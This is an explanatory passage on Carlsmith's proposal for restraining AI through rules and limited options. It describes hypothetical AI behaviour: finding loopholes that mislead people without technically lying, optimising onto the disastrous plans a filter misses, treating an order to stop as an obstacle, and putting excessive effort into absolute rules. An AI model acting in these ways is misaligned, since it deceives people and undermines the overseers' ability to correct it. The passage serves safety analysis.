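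Carlsmith's proposal is most vulnerable where an AI has to pursue a long-term result within the rules. For example, people will want to tell an AI to earn money over ten years without breaking the law, and Carlsmith accepts that some systems will have to do this. The AI then has a reason to look for ways around its constraints. If it will not lie, it may find a plan that misleads people without technically lying. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy. It brings back extremal Goodhart, because the search favours harmful plans that the rule doesn't cover.

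The care-home plans show how a nearly perfect filter can fail. One plan in 10,000 is disastrous. Suppose the AI misses one in a thousand of these, independently each time. If it picks at random among the plans it accepts, the chance of disaster is about one in ten million. But suppose the disastrous plans have the highest proxy scores and the AI picks the highest-scoring plan it accepts. If it searches a million plans, about 100 are disastrous, and there is about a 10% chance that it accepts at least one of them. If it searches 100 million, it accepts about ten disastrous plans and almost certainly chooses one.

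Giving the rule more weight does not help when the AI fails to see that a plan breaks it. Absolute rules also cause problems, since an AI that must never lie may put excessive effort into reducing the tiny chance that something it says is false. A reader commenting on the essay argues that a correctable AI was supposed to have no such conflict between its plans and its constraints. An AI steering towards a task may treat an order to stop as another obstacle. The reader would prefer the AI's main goal to be keeping people in control, but that goal is also a specification that training could get slightly wrong.

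Carlsmith proposes restricting the AI's options as well as its motives. An AI of intermediate ability, working under supervision, has far fewer ways to gain power, so its rules have fewer chances to fail. He hopes that such systems can help researchers find safer ways to build more capable ones. But he calls relying on strange motives to restrain AI systems smarter than humans "extremely dangerous". He also notes that nobody has worked out how fragile the disposition to reject rogue actions is, although his case depends on that disposition being less fragile than a long-term goal.
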